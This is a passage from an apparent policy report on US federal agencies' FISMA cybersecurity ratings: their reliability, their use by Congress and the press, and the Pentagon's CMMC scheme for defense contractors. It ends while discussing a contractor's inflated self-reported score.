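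This was a side effect of the rules. No source shows that DHS moved the Coast Guard's reporting to get a better rating, and its first rating after the move was much worse. Excluding the Coast Guard was defensible once DHS no longer supervised its defenses. But DHS OIG could have recalculated the 2019 levels without the Coast Guard to let readers compare the two years fairly.

The Coast Guard may also have dropped out of the IG ratings altogether. DHS OIG contacted an organization whose name it blacked out, probably the Pentagon's inspector general, and learned that the organization did not audit the Coast Guard in its yearly FISMA review.

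### Changes in what the evaluators count

At a large department, an evaluator's conclusions can depend heavily on which divisions are tested and which tests are used. In 2020 DHS OIG checked computers at four DHS components against the required security settings, and compliance ranged from 57% to 93%. But in a different test of the component with 93%, 281 of its 283 workstations lacked current security updates for Adobe Acrobat.

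None of those four components was among the three whose systems DHS OIG tested in 2019. Rotating the tests is sensible because no component can assume it will be skipped, but some of the change in a rating may then come from the choice of components. Testing the same large divisions every year makes the years easier to compare but gives the other divisions less reason to improve. DHS does not appear to have influenced the choice of components, so any effect on its rating was a side effect of limited testing.

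Changing the questions can also change the ratings. CIGIE found that when OMB cut the list to 20 core metrics in 2022, effective ratings rose by 12 percent among the largest agencies and fell by 9 percent among small ones, and it linked both changes to the switch. These figures are probably percentage points, which would mean that about three more of the 24 large agencies were rated effective. OMB later switched from scoring by the most common level to scoring by an average, which could also change a score without any change in security.

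New metrics sometimes have a grace period. Supply-chain grades did not count toward verdicts until 2022, because agencies needed time to meet new NIST requirements. An IG could therefore call a program effective in 2021 without counting a serious supply-chain weakness. The average grade for overseeing suppliers rose by about 20% in 2022 and 16% in 2023, but it was still the only core metric with a government-wide average at level 2. Some of the early gains may have come from agencies writing policies, which is enough for level 2.

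Adding a difficult topic to the evaluation can also lower an agency's rating when its security has not changed. The identify function, which included the new supply-chain metrics, was the only one whose average fell between 2020 and 2023. CIGIE attributed the 4.7% drop to agencies' difficulties with suppliers and risk management.

Agencies set some of the standards that evaluators apply to them. DHS components had six months to fix a recorded weakness according to DHS OIG's 2019 report, and 12 months according to its 2020 report. A longer deadline reduces the number of overdue repairs even if nobody works faster. There is no sign that DHS made the change for that reason, and it tightened other rules at about the same time. For example, to join a continuous authorization program, a component once needed current authorizations for more than 60% of its systems, but by 2020 the threshold was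 more than 95%.

Agencies can also ask for a lower passing grade, as the Labor Department official did in asking for level 3 to count as effective. That request was a predictable response to incentives, but it was made openly, and OMB has kept the threshold at level 4. An IG can also lower the threshold for a single agency, as EPA's did in 2020.

### Working toward the grade

The Social Security Administration official who complained that one untrained employee makes the agency noncompliant also told GAO that the agency must then divert resources from other, possibly greater, risks to improve its FISMA rating. The last untrained employee may be a weakness, but is unlikely to be the agency's most urgent one.

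This is a predictable response to incentives. The official described pressure to shift resources but gave no figure for how much the agency had shifted. The agency also had a reason to criticize the test, since its IG had rated its program not effective. But an official at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), whose program had a good rating, similarly complained that FISMA work took time away from managing the firewall and responding to incidents.

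The government-wide grades fit the explanation that agencies put their effort into whatever is easiest to complete and prove. In 2021 all ten of the highest-rated metrics concerned security training or incident response, according to CIGIE. Patching and secure settings were among the ten lowest in 2023. But training staff may be easier than maintaining thousands of different machines, in which case the grades would look the same even if agencies didn't care about their ratings.

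The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, prepares for its evaluation more thoroughly than most agencies. According to GAO, the office of GSA's CIO uses checklists based on the FISMA metrics, common problems and earlier findings. They cover things the evaluators will examine, such as whether systems encrypt sensitive data in transit and have proper security plans. Contractors that run systems for GSA fill in their own checklists every quarter or year and must supply evidence, such as scans and tests of their recovery plans.

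GSA also rates itself on each function of NIST's framework and sends the IG its proposed levels, with justifications and supporting documents. Its officials told GAO that such work helped demonstrate progress to the IG. They also said the agency's leaders aim for level 5. In 2022, GSA had the best ratings of the large civilian agencies.

Much of this is good practice. If a checklist leads staff to find and encrypt an unprotected connection, security improves whatever their motive. Self-ratings also give evaluators specific claims to test. GSA's self-ratings do not become its official score, whereas some defense contractors have inflated the scores they gave themselves. But evaluators may start from the agency's proposed level and examine mainly the evidence it has selected, and staff may neglect weaknesses that are not on the checklist.

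GAO's account doesn't show how much the preparation raised GSA's ratings. GAO chose agencies that already had fairly high scores, so it could not tell whether agencies with low scores prepared just as carefully. The National Science Foundation also met regularly with its IG to discuss the metrics, but its rating for the identify function fell from level 5 in 2020 to level 3 in 2022, when fewer metrics counted. A surprise inspection would be a better test of GSA's methods. If its systems did as well as in the scheduled evaluation, the preparation would reflect lasting habits.

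### Inaccurate records

An agency can also get a better score because its records are incomplete. In 2020 the White House wanted agencies to cover 95% of their hardware with tools that detect unauthorized devices. Suppose an agency has 10,000 devices but only 8,000 on its inventory, and the tools cover 7,600. It would report 95% and meet the target, although the true figure is 76%. If its staff then found and recorded the missing 2,000 devices, the agency would know more about its network but miss the target.

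In August 2020 GAO reported that monitoring tools at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration could not accurately count the hardware on their networks. GAO warned that several FISMA metrics depend on such counts. At the end of that fiscal year, 17 of the 23 large civilian agencies reported meeting the hardware target, so some of those reports may have been too favorable. The errors could also make a report too unfavorable if an inventory still included devices that the agency had thrown out.

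The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had a similar problem with the contractors, local governments and other outside organizations with which it shares sensitive personal information. GAO examined 32 of HUD's systems and found that HUD had failed to report some of these organizations for 23 of the systems. HUD also did not track what kinds of sensitive information it shared. For the same fiscal year, HUD's IG gave the department level 3 for the identify function, which is supposed to reflect how well an agency understands its systems, data and risks. GAO did not find that HUD had hidden the missing organizations, so this is evidence of poor records rather than manipulation.

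Inspectors general cannot always confirm what an agency's technology office says. For its 2024 review, GAO interviewed six agencies about the practices that had improved their security, then checked the answers with their IGs. It dropped one agency because the IG noted inconsistencies, but did not name the agency or describe the inconsistencies. One CIO's office gave an innocent explanation for errors in agencies' own figures, saying that agencies often have to guess what information a metric requires.

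Records of repairs can be unreliable too. Agencies keep a list of known weaknesses with a plan for fixing each one. In June 2020 DHS had 12,515 open plans for its unclassified systems, and 2,343 of them were overdue. DHS OIG found that 1,256 of the overdue plans listed a repair cost of less than $50. DHS tells staff to enter $50 when they cannot estimate the cost, so these plans did not follow even that rule. The low figures would not raise a maturity level by themselves, but they would make the repairs harder to budget for.

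An agency may also report that it has finished a fix when it hasn't, as EPA did with two recommendations before its 2020 audit. This comes closest to documented manipulation, because officials made an incorrect formal statement. But the auditors did not show that the officials knew it was incorrect or wanted a better rating.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) seems to have had a similar problem with the weaknesses it tracks itself. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen examined 49 major applications and systems for VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2024*. It made 23 recommendations, including that officials close a weakness only with evidence that they have fixed it well enough, and that VA keep accurate inventories of its software and hardware. VA disagreed with 11 of the recommendations. Some of the 23 addressed problems that audits had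 also found in several earlier years.

A count of open recommendations is a poor measure of progress. VA OIG closed all 23 recommendations from this audit on 27 July 2026 and openly marked every one "not implemented". The number of open recommendations from the audit therefore fell from 23 to zero, although VA had not carried out any of them. The firm had planned to follow up on them in its next audit, so newer recommendations may have replaced them.

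### Do the safeguards work?

Outside auditors can resist pressure from the agency. In 2019, Social Security officials argued that their program deserved a rating one level higher, but the auditors stood by their rating, according to Nextgov's news report *IG* (2019). One case is little evidence of how often auditors give way, and those who soften a rating before publishing their report may leave no public trace of the disagreement.

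Hiring a firm also doesn't help much if the firm examines only part of the agency. For the 2020 evaluation of DHS, a contractor reviewed the Secret Service, the Transportation Security Administration and the Science and Technology Directorate, and rated all three at level 4 or 5 for the identify function. Those ratings may have been right, but they didn't cover FEMA, where authorizations were missing.

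CIGIE's evaluation guide should make it harder for an agency to get a high level with weak evidence, but IGs' verdicts were still inconsistent two years after it came out. As of March 2022, CIGIE and its partners had not updated the guide since fiscal year 2019, although they released a new guide to the core metrics later that year. The evaluation guide may have helped IGs grade individual metrics more consistently, but nobody appears to have compared their grades from before and after its release.

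The evidence for repeat testing is stronger. EPA's auditors found the two unfinished repairs by checking the agency's claims the following year. DHS OIG's yearly counts of unauthorized systems showed a problem that the maturity level did not. But repeat testing does not ensure that an agency fixes a problem, as the repeated findings at VA show.

Yearly testing can also come too soon for an agency to fix earlier problems. An Education Department official told GAO that the department receives its findings in October or November, writes a plan in December and faces the next audit in February. Some repeated findings may therefore reflect only a lack of time. The USAID official suggested an evaluation every two years. IG officials disagreed, and some preferred to test mature agencies less often than weak ones. Testing mature agencies less often would save work, but a mistakenly high rating would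 also last longer.

Government auditing standards require each inspector general's audit office to undergo a peer review by another organization, usually every three years. The reviewers check the office's quality controls and a selection of its audits against professional standards. They do not grade the agency's cybersecurity again, so they could easily approve an office whose FISMA levels were too generous. No FISMA rating is known to have changed because of a peer review.

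Publishing the figures behind a rating gives outsiders a chance to find what the evaluators missed or discounted. DHS OIG blacked out its count of unauthorized systems in the public version of its 2019 report, then published the same figures a year later beside those for 2020. Until then, readers could not see that the number had risen in the rest of the department while the rating for the identify function went from level 1 to level 4.

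## Have the ratings informed Congress and the public?

The ratings have informed Congress more than the public, but they often arrive late and are easy to misread. Committees have turned them into letter grades, cited them in investigations and used them to argue for a new security law, which Congress has not passed. Outside government, trade journalists seem to be the main readers. In the best-known case, Congress asked its hardest questions about the OPM inspector general's warnings only after the agency's records had been stolen.

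### Did the information arrive?

FISMA requires OMB to report to Congress by 1 March each year on agencies' security in the previous year. The report collects the agencies' ratings in one place, but OMB has usually published it months after 1 March.

| Fiscal year covered | Date of OMB's report |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | August or September 2019 |
| 2019 | May 2020 |
| 2020 | May 2021 |
| 2021 | 14 September 2022 |
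| 2022 | 1 May 2023 |
| 2023 | May or June 2024 |

These dates come mainly from notes in CIGIE's 2024 review and in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2023* (2024), a report on a reform bill. Congress may have received some of the reports before the public did, but the public could not read the fiscal year 2021 report until 16 days before the end of fiscal year 2022.

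The latest annual report that is easy to find is OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024), which covers fiscal year 2023. The next two were due in March 2025 and March 2026, but OMB does not appear to have published either. It may have sent them to Congress without posting them. If it did not send them, the newest complete list of ratings describes agencies as they were more than three years ago, and anyone who wants a later list has to compile it from the IGs' separate reports.

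Other bodies have only partly filled the gap. GAO published the fiscal year 2022 ratings of the 23 large civilian agencies in January 2024, 15 months after that year ended. CIGIE published its own government-wide analysis in May 2024, nearly ten years after the 2014 act. According to MeriTalk, this was the first time the council had examined the IGs' results together.

Congress cannot judge whether the ratings mean anything unless it also knows about break-ins. Agencies must notify it of each "major" incident, which OMB defines as one likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence. Congress received no such notices in fiscal year 2018, when agencies recorded 31,107 incidents. It received three in 2019, six in 2020 and 11 in 2023. The rise was not steady, since GAO counted only three major incidents for 2022, though the Senate Homeland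 Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described a rising trend.

The committee thought the definition of a major incident was too loose. After the SolarWinds compromise, some agencies declared a major incident to Congress, but others that the press had named as victims did not. Senator Gary Peters had to write to 26 agencies to ask whether the hackers had reached them. The problem may have continued since then. In October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* that GAO was expected to criticize the Department of Homeland Security for telling Congress late about several incidents. His source was an unnamed person familiar with the review.

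### Was it understood?

House committees have twice converted FISMA results into letter grades, first in the 2000s and again from 2018. Letter grades are familiar to legislators with no background in security, who may not know how to interpret a rating such as "consistently implemented".

The earlier report cards were associated with Tom Davis, a Virginia Republican who sponsored the 2002 act. The committee gave the government as a whole a D for 2003, a D+ for 2004 and 2005, and a C- for 2006, according to eWeek's *Uncle Sam Gets a C-Minus for Information Security*. Davis called the progress encouraging but said he was still concerned about large agencies such as Defense and Homeland Security.

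The committee based the grades on what agencies and their IGs had told OMB. The House Oversight Committee Republicans' *FISMA Grades* explains the method for fiscal year 2006. Staff gave each answer points in proportion to how much of a task the agency had completed, up to a total of 100. For instance, an agency got no points for including half or fewer of its known weaknesses in its repair plans, and full points for including 96% or more. A total of 90 earned an A-, and anything below 60 earned an F.

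These grades mostly measured how much work agencies had completed, more than how well they had done it. The committee noted that agencies had certified a higher percentage of their systems, which raised their scores, while IGs continued to find weaknesses in the certification process. It also noted that some agencies reported few or no security incidents. Such a report could mean that an agency had few incidents or that it had failed to notice them. The maturity scale was partly a response to this kind of problem.

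The second set of grades belongs to a wider scorecard under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), a 2014 law on how agencies buy and manage technology. About twice a year, the House Oversight Committee graded the 24 largest agencies on subjects such as software projects and cost savings. The committee chose the scoring methods, and GAO collected and scored the data. The committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018), published that May, was the first to preview a FISMA grade. Defense received no FISMA grade.

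At first the cyber grade combined the IGs' ratings with agencies' progress on White House security targets. In 2021 OMB stopped publishing data on that progress. The House Oversight Committee's *COR Biannual Scorecard* (2022) therefore used only the IGs' ratings for 2021, and the grades fell sharply.

| Scorecard | A or B | C | D | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2018 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| December 2021 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
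| July 2022 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Between December 2021 and July 2022, the cyber grades of 18 agencies fell, five stayed the same and none rose. Justice, Labor, Treasury and Homeland Security each dropped from B to D. Nothing suggests that security got so much worse in seven months. The committee explained the missing data in a footnote and acknowledged that the change had affected many agencies' overall grades. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Data Gaps Lower FITARA Scores* also focused on the missing data, so attentive readers had a fair chance of understanding why the grades fell.

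A more basic flaw in the new formula was that it treated ranks as percentages. The committee averaged an agency's maturity levels across the five functions, divided by five and graded the result like an exam. An agency at level 3 throughout scored 60%, a D, and one at level 4 throughout scored 80%, a B. Even an agency at level 1 throughout would have scored 20%. But nobody designed level 3, "consistently implemented", to mean 60% of perfect security. The Environmental Protection Agency received a D and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a C, although their IGs had rated both programs effective.

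The committee's averages match those calculated from the levels in GAO's table for 22 of the 23 agencies. The committee gave OPM 2.4, while GAO's levels average 2.2. OPM would have received an F either way.

Most of this was not visible in the overall grades. In July 2022, HHS and the State Department each got an F for cybersecurity but a B overall, because they did well on other subjects, such as cost savings.

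The December 2022 scorecard had a new cybersecurity category. According to Executive Gov, 14 agencies scored above 80% in it, and Interior scored lowest, at 68%. HHS, which had scored 52% in July, now had 88%, the same as Justice. Yet the HHS program was in the middle of its run of six "not effective" ratings. The new scores probably came from OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Progress Report for Fiscal Year 2022*, which used FISMA metrics to measure progress on a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity. An agency can meet many of that order's milestones, such as encrypting more systems, and still have a poorly managed program. Both HHS scores could therefore be accurate, but a member of Congress who remembered only the grades would have concluded that HHS had greatly improved its security in five months.

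Gerry Connolly, the Virginia Democrat who did most to promote the FITARA scorecard, kept issuing it after his party lost the House majority in January 2023. He represented the same northern Virginia district as Davis had, which is home to many federal employees and technology contractors. Connolly died in May 2025, and it is unclear whether Congress still gives agencies a cyber grade in 2026. An interested member can bring the ratings to a larger audience, but successors don't have to continue the work.

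Journalists covering OMB's annual reports tend to lead with the number of security incidents, which is a poor guide to how secure agencies are. Federal News Network's *Agency cybersecurity incidents grew by almost 10% last year* and Executive Gov's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023* both put the increase in their headlines when covering the fiscal year 2023 report. The Executive Gov article gave the total as 32,211, up 9.9%.

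The size of that increase depends on which figure one uses for 2022. A rise of 9.9% implies about 29,300 incidents that year, but OMB had given 30,659 in its previous annual report, which would make the increase about 5%. OMB may have had a good reason to revise its count. Most of the incidents were minor, as Executive Gov pointed out, and the headlines didn't show which agencies had good security programs.

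### Was it used?

The breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the clearest case of Congress having access to an inspector general's warnings for years before acting on them. OPM holds federal employees' personnel records and, at the time, also ran most of the government's background investigations.

Since fiscal year 2007, the inspector general (IG) of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had reported serious weaknesses in how the agency managed security. In the November 2014 FISMA audit, the IG found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorization. OPM also lacked a complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, and none of the 47 systems required staff to log in with a government identity card. The IG recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the systems that had no valid authorization.

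OPM had done some of what the IG wanted. It was moving its scattered security staff under the chief information officer, and in the same audit the IG downgraded the management problem from a "material weakness" to the less severe "significant deficiency". But the director, Katherine Archuleta, did not shut the systems down. In April 2015, OPM discovered intruders in its network. That summer it disclosed that they had taken the personnel records of about 4.2 million people and the background-investigation records of 21.5 million, which included details of their finances, relatives and mental health.

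At a House hearing in June 2015, the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, asked Archuleta why she had rejected the IG's advice. She answered that OPM had to weigh other duties, such as making sure retirees received their benefits. The IG's office told the same committee about a long history of failures that it had already reported in its yearly audits. Archuleta resigned in July. The committee's Republican staff concluded in a 2016 report that OPM could have prevented or greatly limited the theft if it had adopted basic required controls sooner.

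The shutdown that the IG recommended in November 2014 might have protected some of the personnel records, which the intruders took in December. It would have come too late for the background-investigation files, which they copied in July and August. The warnings from earlier years are stronger evidence of a missed opportunity, because OPM had time to act on them and Congress had time to ask why it had not.

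The case also provides little evidence about maturity ratings, because the 2014 audit came before the five-level scale and contained findings but no levels. A "level 1" on a list of agencies might have drawn attention sooner than a long audit did, but so many agencies have had poor ratings since then that one more might not have stood out.

#### The Senate's investigations

Congress has since used the IGs' work even when no disaster at a particular agency prompted it. In June 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Cybersecurity: America's Data at Risk*. Its staff had read ten years of IG reports on eight agencies: the departments of Homeland Security, State, Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, and Education, and the Social Security Administration. Seven of the eight had failed to protect personal information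 adequately, six had failed to install security updates promptly, and five lacked accurate inventories.

This was a good use of the material because problems that look routine in one year's report are more worrying when they recur for a decade. The staff relied more on the auditors' written findings than on the maturity levels, most of which had existed for only two years.

The full Senate committee reviewed the same eight agencies again in *Federal Cybersecurity: America's Data Still at Risk*, published in August 2021. The report gave them an average grade of C- and found that only Homeland Security had an effective program. But that rating was for fiscal year 2020, when the department's IG left out the Coast Guard. A Senate staff member who compared only the ratings could easily have taken the department as a model for the other seven.

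#### A reform bill

The 2021 investigation led to legislation. In March 2022, the Senate passed a three-part package that included a FISMA reform. Congress enacted the other two parts that year, which covered reporting attacks on critical infrastructure and approving cloud services for government use, but it did not enact the FISMA reform. Peters and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced another version in July 2023, and the committee approved it later that month.

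In its report on the bill, the committee cited the 2021 investigation and two GAO reviews as evidence that agencies "continue to receive poor marks for cybersecurity". All three sources drew heavily on IGs' ratings, so the ratings did help to make the case for reform. The bill itself was mostly about other things. It would have:

- defined major incidents in law, and required a notice from every affected agency when one cause, such as SolarWinds, led to incidents at several of them
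- required each agency to assess its risks continuously and use the results to decide how to spend its security budget
- made agencies' own FISMA reports due every two years instead of every year
- written into law the roles of CISA and the national cyber director, offices that did not exist in 2014

The change to reporting every two years would have saved staff time but given Congress older information. Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, proposed several amendments on privacy and on limiting CISA's powers, and most failed on close votes. The committee did not publish its report until 9 December 2024, more than 16 months after it approved the bill. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Inspectors general were still evaluating agencies under the 2014 act in the fall of 2026.

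#### The press, the courts and everyone else

Individual IG reports do get press coverage, mostly from outlets for people who work in government technology or sell to it. Some of this coverage tells readers more than the overall rating does. In October 2026, *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had not applied its security measures consistently. The article's headline mentioned the staff shortage, and its summary included the bureau CIO's objection that the IG's report lacked context and overlooked "significant improvements".

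The press also covers GAO's reviews. Strout (2022), in *Most federal agencies still aren’t meeting cybersecurity targets*, reported GAO's finding that agencies had applied security policies inconsistently in fiscal year 2020. The article came out the day after GAO's report, but more than 15 months after that fiscal year ended.

People outside government and the trade press seem to make little use of the ratings, partly because they can seldom act on them. A taxpayer who distrusts the tax agency's security, for example, cannot switch to another agency the way a bank customer can switch banks. Insurers have little reason to study the ratings because the federal government generally covers its own losses. Academic researchers could use them, but much of the other data they would need is not public.

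The courts are one important exception. Federal employees and their unions sued OPM after the breach, and a trial judge dismissed the case. In June 2019, a federal appeals court in Washington revived the claim that OPM had willfully failed to protect their records. The judges relied on the IG's repeated warnings, which made it hard for OPM to argue that it had merely been careless. In 2022, OPM and a contractor agreed to settle for $63 million. The employees could use the IG's reports because the reports were public and specific. A rating alone would have been weaker evidence, since it would not have shown that managers knew about the particular failings that let the intruders in.

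### Did agencies change?

The number of large civilian agencies with effective programs has changed little since IGs began using the full scale.

| Fiscal year | Effective, of 23 |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | 6 |
| 2018 | 6 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 8 |

The total for 2023 was probably about eight again, since CIGIE found that roughly one more large agency was effective that year than in 2020. The rise to eight in 2022 is weak evidence of improvement, because OMB cut the number of metrics at the same time.

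The same agencies tend to be rated effective from year to year. GAO lists five with effective programs in 2021, none of them a cabinet department: the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). All five were rated effective again in 2022, when the Departments of Education, Justice and Homeland Security joined them.

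CIGIE's figure of about 60% for 2020 to 2023 is much higher than eight out of 23. It covers more than 80 agencies, most of them small, and gives a tiny council the same weight as HHS. It is a fair measure of how many programs are effective, but someone who wants to know whether the government protects most of its sensitive records should give more weight to the large agencies.

The count of verdicts can also stay flat while agencies improve below the threshold. From 2021 to 2023, the average level rose for 18 of the 20 core metrics, according to CIGIE. From 2020 to 2023, the average for recovering from incidents rose by 11.6% and the average for detecting them by 11.0%. These gains matter, but 11% of a level near 3 is only about a third of a level. The core metric for detecting and analyzing incidents fell by 6%.

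Without an annual report from OMB, the results for fiscal year 2025 have to come from individual IGs.

| Agency | Result for fiscal year 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| HHS | Not effective for the sixth year in a row; level 3 on core metrics |
| OPM | Level 2, with an average of 2.49 |
| HUD | Average of 3.13 on core metrics |
| SBA | Short of effective; below the baseline in nine of ten domains |
| EPA | Effective; level 4 on 19 of 25 metrics |
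| USAID | Effective, for the part of the year up to 14 April |

These six are only a sample, so they cannot show whether the total has changed since 2023. Some of them have changed slowly. HUD's five functions averaged 2.8 in 2021, and it scored 3.13 in 2025, though the metrics are not the same. SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* reports that the Small Business Administration had written policies but did not apply them consistently. FedScoop reported that the agency still reached level 5 for incident response, an area where ratings are high across the government.

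OPM has had more reason to improve than almost any other agency. Ten years after the breach, it was at level 2 overall and still at level 1 for its inventories of software and data. The IG had complained in 2014 that OPM lacked a complete inventory.

USAID had one of the best records, and USAID OIG's *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program Through April 14, 2025* rated it effective again, with some concerns. The government closed the agency less than three months after the review period ended, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. The closure removed one of the few consistently effective programs from the total, which will make later counts harder to compare.

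Officials at all 24 large agencies told GAO that FISMA had improved their programs. This is compatible with the flat totals, because an agency may have improved a good deal without reaching level 4, and without FISMA its security might have worsened as its systems aged and attackers became more skilled. No comparable group of agencies has gone without ratings, so there is no direct way to tell how much of any improvement is due to the ratings.

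Agencies eventually carry out most of GAO's cybersecurity recommendations. GAO made about 3,800 between 2010 and January 2022, and about 880 were still open at the end of that period. Some had been open for years, and GAO counts minor and major fixes equally, but the figures suggest that auditors have more influence than the verdicts alone would indicate.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has moved more slowly. *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations* (Jamison, 2026) reported that 17 of the 19 recommendations in VA's latest audit repeated earlier ones. The fiscal year 2024 audit had made 23, so VA may have fixed a handful of problems since then, though auditors sometimes merge recommendations. The new audit probably explains why VA's IG had just closed the older recommendations.

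Findings recur partly because audits are so close together, which the Education Department official complained about to GAO. Replacing a login system or inventorying every device can take more than a year. When it does, the next evaluation will find the same weakness, and the rating will not improve even if the work is on schedule. But the timing of audits cannot explain six failing years at HHS or a decade of inventory problems at OPM.

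The other reason is that a bad rating has no automatic consequence. An IG can recommend changes but not order them. CISA can issue binding directives, but the Homeland Security IG found that it has no power to make agencies obey them. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in one such directive, on the security settings of cloud services. OMB has more leverage because it oversees agencies' technology budgets, and Congress decides their funding. There is no well-known case of either changing an agency's funding because of its FISMA rating.

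Congressional attention can still improve agencies' performance. All 24 large agencies reached an A on the FITARA scorecard for managing software licenses and for consolidating data centers, and GAO considered the scorecards effective oversight tools. Those two tasks are narrower than running a good security program, and agencies can finish them. They also had clear targets that Congress checked repeatedly over several years.

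When that pressure weakens, agencies have less reason to prioritize security work. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026) examined whether 22 large civilian agencies had created and maintained inventories of equipment such as building controls and connected medical devices. The first inventories were due in September 2024. Two years later, only seven agencies had fully met OMB's requirements. Agencies blamed technical problems, limited resources and competing priorities. GAO added that OMB had not issued updated guidance for fiscal year 2026, which left agencies without a deadline or a clear reason to put the work first.

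## What graded security schemes exist for private companies and AI developers?

For private companies, the closest equivalent to the FISMA ratings is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets security levels for defense contractors. The Pentagon dropped the maturity grades from CMMC in 2021, and in July 2026 it suspended a planned expansion of outside assessments. Researchers have also proposed graded schemes for AI developers, but neither the European Union nor California requires developers to obtain a grade.

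### Three things a grade can measure

A security grade can describe how well an organization manages its security, what kind of attacker it should be able to stop, or how strong the evidence for its claims is. A company would get a different grade on each scale if it patched its computers on a strict schedule, could keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, and had no outside confirmation of either.

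| What the grade measures | Question it answers | Schemes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | Does the organization follow good security practices, and will it keep doing so? | FISMA ratings; CMMC |
| Attacker | Who should fail to break in? | RAND's security levels for AI developers |
| Evidence | How thoroughly has someone checked, and could the company have fooled them? | AI Assurance Levels |

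CMMC is the hardest of these schemes to classify. Its first version graded management directly. In the current version, a contractor's level depends on how sensitive its information is, and higher levels require more practices and usually a stricter check. It is still mainly a management scheme, because assessors check whether a company has carried out a list of practices and do not try to break in.

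### CMMC: from five levels to three

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and many of them keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Since 2016 the department has required contractors to meet 110 security requirements if they hold "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is not secret but is protected by law or government policy. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies did not meet these requirements consistently. Congress ordered a new framework that December, and in 2020 the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify that contractors were doing what they had already promised.

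The first version had five levels, each covering both "practices" and "processes", according to *DoD withdraws the unpublished Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2021) on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts. Practices were technical controls, and processes measured how firmly the company had established them. The process levels went from performing the practices to documenting, managing, reviewing and finally optimizing them, much like the scale that federal IGs use. A contractor had to reach the required level on both, and an outside assessor had to certify that it had.

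In March 2021 the Department of Defense began an internal review of this version, informed by more than 850 public comments. That November it announced a simpler version in a notice, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021). It removed all of the maturity processes, the practices unique to CMMC, and levels 2 and 4, and it let some contractors assess themselves.

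The comments mostly asked for lower costs and closer alignment with existing federal standards. Small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, were especially worried about paying for outside assessments. Levels 2 and 4 were easy to cut because the CMMC program had invented their requirements, while levels 1, 3 and 5 drew on existing federal guidance, according to McGuireWoods' *Department of Defense Introduces Revamped Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* (2021). The department dropped the maturity grades because they were an extra burden. It had no evidence on whether they predicted good security, since the first version's interim rule had taken effect only a year earlier.

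The revised program became a formal rule in October 2024, and a second rule brought it into contracts from 10 November 2025. It has these levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, or an outside firm if the information is defense-related, every three years |
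| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years, after the company has passed level 2 |

A senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements. The Pentagon office that needs the product or service decides which level a contract requires. A company at level 1 may have excellent security but handle nothing that calls for level 2, so the levels do not rank companies the way the FISMA levels rank agencies.

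A level 2 assessment also scores the company, which starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is -203. A company with at least 88 points can receive a conditional pass if its remaining gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to close them.

CMMC would do little to protect an AI developer's main secrets, even if the developer worked for the Pentagon. Controlled unclassified information excludes information in a company's own systems that did not come from the government and was not created for it. Commercial model weights would normally fall outside that definition.

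### Who checks, and who sees the results

The contractor chooses and pays the outside firm that assesses it at level 2, so the firm has a commercial reason to be lenient that a firm hired by an IG does not have. The Cyber AB, a private organization with a no-cost Pentagon contract, authorizes the level 2 firms after the Pentagon tests each firm's own security.

The results are not public. Companies submit their self-assessments to a Pentagon database called the Supplier Performance Risk System, and the department keeps the results of outside assessments in another. A contractor can see its own results but not a competitor's, and a large contractor that wants to know a supplier's score has to ask the supplier. The Cyber AB has a public directory of more than 5,300 organizations and people in the certification business, which helps companies find an assessor but doesn't include contractors'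 scores.

Secrecy matters less for CMMC than it would for FISMA ratings, because a contractor without the required CMMC level cannot win the contract, while an agency with a poor rating faces little beyond embarrassment. But secrecy also prevents competitors, journalists and researchers from spotting a score that looks too good.

### Inflated scores

The best-documented false score came from MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104, close to the maximum. A consultant told it in July 2022 that its actual score was -142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its cybersecurity, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

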